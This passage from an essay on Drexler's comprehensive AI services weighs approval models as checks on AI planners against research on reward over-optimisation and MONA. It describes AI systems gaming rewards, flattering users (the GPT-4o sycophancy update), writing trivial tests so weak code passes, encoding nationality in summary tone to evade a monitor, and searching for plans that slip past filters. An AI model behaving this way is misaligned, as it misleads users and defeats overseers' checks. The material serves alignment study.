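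It also doesn't cover the planner. In section 25, Drexler warns against optimising advice to produce results. An adviser rewarded for results does best when clients follow its advice, so it has an incentive to make that advice persuasive. A plan that would produce 10 units of benefit, with a 50% chance of acceptance, has an expected benefit of 5. A plan worth 7 with a 90% chance scores 6.3, so the adviser recommends the worse plan, or learns to oversell it. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on what would happen if the client accepted it. The first plan then scores 10 and the second 7, and persuasion adds nothing. This would remove the incentive, but he expects that competition will often favour manipulative systems anyway unless something counteracts it. An approval model could make matters worse, because a planner can test many versions of a proposal on it and keep the one that people would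 find most appealing.

### Separate services or one integrated system

These safeguards all require the approval model to stay separate from the systems it checks. Shah doubted that it would. In his summary, he wrote that the lesson of deep learning was that systems trained end to end, with a single process adjusting everything from input to output, work better than systems assembled from designed parts. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

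Drexler answered by email, and Shah posted parts of the exchange with his permission. Drexler thought that a single agent looks simpler only because its machinery is hidden. General intelligence covers many tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, so it isn't clear what it would mean to train the whole thing end to end. He expected any well-designed system to have few direct links between unrelated skills, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek. He attributed this separation to the structure of the tasks, while Shah suspected that it came from the limits of human minds. Drexler did allow for close integration where it helped. Services could exchange information in forms that people can't read, and developers could jointly train services that often work together.

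Drexler's report gives the example of children chasing balls, who are rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A driving system that learned about people only from driving might handle them badly, while one that used a broad model of human behaviour, trained elsewhere, would be able to predict what they would do. The same reasoning favours a shared approval model over relying on what each service learns about people's objections from its own task.

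Shah's response narrowed the disagreement. He claimed that an integrated system would perform better at any particular task, given enough data, computing power and model size. He agreed that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike their training data. That is a large concession for approval models, since strange plans most need checking, but companies may choose systems by their everyday performance. Shah expected closer integration to make systems more opaque, so the safety advantages of CAIS would no longer apply. It would be harder to tell what information a component lacked or to notice malicious behaviour. He thought it plausible that an integrated system might still avoid the classic dangers of an AGI agent if it remained specialised for bounded tasks.

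Joint training would be a particular problem for an approval model. If developers trained a planner and its approval model together to maximise the number of completed tasks, rejected plans would lower the score. Training could then raise the score by making the planner's proposals more acceptable or by making the approval model more lenient. To prevent the latter, developers would need to train the approval model only on human judgments, or keep it fixed while training the planner. This is easy while the two models are separate, but there is no obvious equivalent once they have merged into one network.

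In a review about two years later, Shah wrote that structured systems would perform the most complex tasks at any given time. End-to-end systems would gradually take over those tasks, while people found harder ones for structured systems. He expected this pattern to hold until slightly beyond human-level AI. If he was right, separate approval checks would last longest on the newest and most complex tasks, which are also the ones on which people have recorded the fewest opinions.

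Shah has since become head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described how hard it is to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints. A change meant to improve safety will have unexpected effects on the other constraints. This difficulty is some evidence for his prediction about integration. It is also an argument for keeping certain checks outside the main model, where developers can change them without disturbing everything else. Drexler (2023), in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, still thought the services model fitted reality quite well.

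### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed the report with Drexler several times. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's evidence for the second half was partly his own experience of writing the post. He had to keep Drexler's ideas in mind as a whole, revise his impression of them as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the idea and pass it to another to write the essay. An overseer would also have to coordinate the services on unfamiliar tasks. It would need broad knowledge and long periods to carry out and monitor plans, and if it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo also expected companies to remove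 people from the process. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy is an expense, and the system that replaces them may be given an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Ngo didn't apply the dilemma to approval models, but it fits them fairly well. A weak approval model could recognise a plan that involves theft, but it would be of little use against a five-year plan to restructure a hospital's supply contracts if the harm came from the combination of many reasonable steps. It might approve the plan because each step looked harmless, or refer so many decisions to human reviewers that the hospital switched it off. A strong model would have to understand the plan about as well as the planner did and predict how people would react to each consequence. People would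 then find its judgments hard to verify, and its predictions of what they would accept would be valuable to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

Drexler answers the safety half of the objection better than the half about competition. An approval model, like a translator, can know a great deal without becoming an agent, so it doesn't threaten people in the way a powerful overseer might. The greater danger is what other systems do with its predictions. Competition is a harder problem because checking plans takes time and sometimes blocks profitable ones. Dai had already imagined a hurried developer who took a planning service designed for human readers and altered it to send its plans straight to a machine. Such a developer could also leave out the approval model.

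## What language models show about predicting and using approval

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section and wrote of section 22, on approval models, "This has happened". Large language models, which learn from text by predicting what comes next, already contained models of human approval that developers could improve and apply. An AI system can consult such a model and conclude that it shouldn't maximise paperclips or make people happy through forced brain surgery, provided that, in Drexler's words, it "at least attempts to serve humans". He added that most AI nightmares involve felonies, so consulting the law would help too.

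Language models also surprised Drexler, who had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services. One language model can translate, write code and give medical information, so the model that predicts whether people would approve of a plan can be the same one that wrote it.

### Predicting everyday judgments

There is strong evidence that language models can predict ordinary approval, at least for the United States. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates were off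 by 0.68 points on average, which was closer to the group average than any participant came. Three later models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were each more accurate than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison favors the models because the participants gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average. Someone who hates dogs on buses counts as inaccurate even if she knows that most people don't mind them. But an approval model is supposed to predict what other people think, and an error of 0.68 on a ten-point scale is small even without the comparison.

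Some individual errors were much larger. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people gave it 6.43, perhaps because they had hymns and scripture in mind. The four models' errors also tended to be in the same direction, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. That is a problem for Drexler's idea of using other AI systems as critics, because a second model will catch some of the first one's mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

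Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to what Drexler described, since its developers trained it specifically to predict moral judgments. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. On examples held back from training, its answers matched people's 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi could also account for context. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong.

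The held-back examples came from the same collections as the training data, so the 92.8% is a poor guide to how Delphi would handle a strange plan. The Japan Times (2021) reported that when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil tried the public version, he got the answer that he should kill one person to save 100 others, but not to save 101. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that Delphi can get wrong but people rarely would. They built a version that combined Delphi's predictions with ten general moral rules, such as a rule against killing. It did 3.7% better on morally charged questions designed to trip the system up, and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. This modestly supports Drexler's suggestion that a system should consult the law as well as a model of approval.

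### Other societies, and other people's business

Most of the people whose judgments trained Delphi were educated white Americans. It labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean. Newer and larger models have a similar weakness. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. On average, the models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones.

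The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the predictions with the survey results across societies, and the average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary things like talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because the models learn from text, and people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour than over reading newspapers. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

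Drexler wanted approval models to predict disagreement and people's views on interference. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that language models' answers varied significantly less than people's, and that the models overestimated how punitive and interventionist the enforcement of norms is. People mostly preferred restraint. A planning service that relied on such a model might correctly predict that the neighbours dislike loud music but wrongly predict that they would want someone to confiscate the speakers.

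Another difficulty with learning from records of what people do is that people may judge an AI system by a different standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Participants agreed on the most appropriate choice whether the decision-maker was a person or a language model, but overall they rated the language model's choices as less appropriate. Approval of a doctor who breaks bad news bluntly may therefore be weak evidence that people would approve of a machine doing the same. Developers can collect judgments of AI conduct directly, and probably should, but Drexler's millions of person-years of recorded life contain very little AI conduct.

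These errors don't undermine Drexler's 2023 verdict on the plans he mentioned, since no society in the survey is likely to approve of forced brain surgery. They matter more when approval models are used to choose between ordinary plans rather than to veto outrageous ones.

### What happens when a system searches for approval

Developers can use an approval model as a filter, to check plans that another system has made, or as a training target, so that its scores change the system that makes the plans. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi as a filter, to pick the most morally positive sentences from those a story-writing model proposed. Human readers rated the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives on measures such as care and fairness, and the language was no worse.

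Filtering is safer than training on the scores, but only if the planner doesn't try too many plans. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of unacceptable plans and its errors are independent. If a planner submits 100 unacceptable plans, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A planner that keeps submitting plans until one passes can therefore get an unacceptable plan through without trying to deceive anyone.

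A similar thing happens when a planner keeps the plan with the highest score. Let $A$ be a plan's true approval and $E$ the approval model's error, so that the score is $S = A + E$. Suppose $A$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. The expected true approval of a plan that scores 4 is then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid S = 4] = 4 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = 4 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2$$

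Half of the score is error. If the model's error had only a quarter of the variance of true approval, the plan's expected true approval would be 3.2. In both cases a higher score still means a better plan on average, so searching harder finds plans that fall short of their scores but does not lead to worse ones.

Real reward models can behave worse than this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges, because enough human ratings would have been too expensive to collect. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then looked for answers that the smaller models scored highly, either by training a language model further or by having it generate many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The quality of the answers, as measured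 by the large model, rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

For keeping the best of many answers, they found that the true gain followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. At twice that distance it has gone, and the answers are no better than if nobody had selected them. Keeping the best answer never changes the system that writes the answers, so a developer can over-optimise an approval model without training anything on it.

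Independent, normally distributed error can't produce that fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite case, a model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The model is inaccurate but ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of selection will do harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that a search will find.

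More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only about 40% when $M$ increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The paper's theory also implies that developers should increase optimisation pressure only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The experiments again used a model as the "true" reward, so they don't capture cases where human judges are mistaken.

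Drexler's remark that approval models can be improved therefore needs some care, because a model that predicts approval more accurately can be worse for training other systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on reward models that reason before giving a score. On validation tests, they consistently beat models that gave a score immediately, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained another system on their scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how badly training on a proxy score can turn out. As a legal-reasoning model trained, its score rose and its answers gained citations, legal jargon and length. On a test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

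### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a version of this problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

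Many users probably did like the replies when they read them, so this was not only a failure to predict approval. Someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that takes their side, then wish a month later that it hadn't. The ratings measured the flattered user's immediate approval of a single reply, and a more accurate model of those ratings would have made the problem worse. The street surveys about the wetland had the same flaw.

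### Approving one step at a time

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way of training on approval that removes one incentive to cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for everything that follows from an action. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make later steps score well. In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), each action $a$ in a situation $s$ earns only

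$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. This is close to Christiano's approval-directed agent, with the addition of a training method and experiments.

In one experiment, a language model wrote software tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made poor code look good. With MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better code, even though the overseer gave the same feedback in both cases and did not need to notice the cheating.

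Another experiment had a model summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote instead that the teacher had "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. MONA prevented this too, but the hidden signals came back when the researchers based the overseer's approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker went on to do. This suggests that approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible beforehand, not how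 well it turned out.

MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to win undeserved approval, so it would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people. Shah had argued that an approval model trained on past records has no reason to manipulate anyone, but an agent trained on approval does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves this incentive in place for the current step. They also expect the agent to perform somewhat worse, because it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems.

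Their overseers were not the broad models of human approval that Drexler had in mind. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried a learned overseer in the simplest of their environments, a small grid where an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the overseer's approval was exact. Because the agent rarely finished anything, it also had few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

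### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make people less worried about value specification, because GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and anyone could query it and read its answers. He claimed that one part of the problem, getting a usable description of what people value, had turned out easier than earlier writers had implied. He didn't claim that this solved alignment, or that those writers had expected AI systems never to understand human values.

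Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable system to understand what people want, since that helps it predict the world. Their concern was how to get a system to pursue what people want. Bensinger had made the point ten years earlier in a post called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But a system with the wrong goal can still predict well, and it may behave well for as long as that serves the goal.

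Barnett and the institute are partly answering different questions. Barnett is right that a readable, reasonably accurate source of human judgments is useful, and that none was available in 2015. But the over-optimisation results count against treating such a source as a finished specification. A function can match people's judgments about nearly every outcome they would normally consider and still fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. The institute is right that a system's knowledge doesn't determine its goals, but this doesn't show that the goals will be bad, and it leaves open how often training that rewards helpful behaviour also produces a system whose goal is to help.

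Drexler's condition concedes the institute's point. He agrees with Barnett that the knowledge is available, but claims only that a system already trying to serve people can use it. Elsewhere in the review, he observes that language models can act as an agent with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. In either case, the model has the same knowledge of what people approve of.

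The services model partly avoids this problem because a developer or regulator, rather than the planner, can consult the approval model and reject any plan that fails, even if the planner gives no weight to approval. This works well for a planner that produces a few proposals, never sees the scores and has no stake in which proposal people choose. A planner with its own aims would have a reason to use each rejection to learn what the check misses, and to keep searching for a plan that passes.
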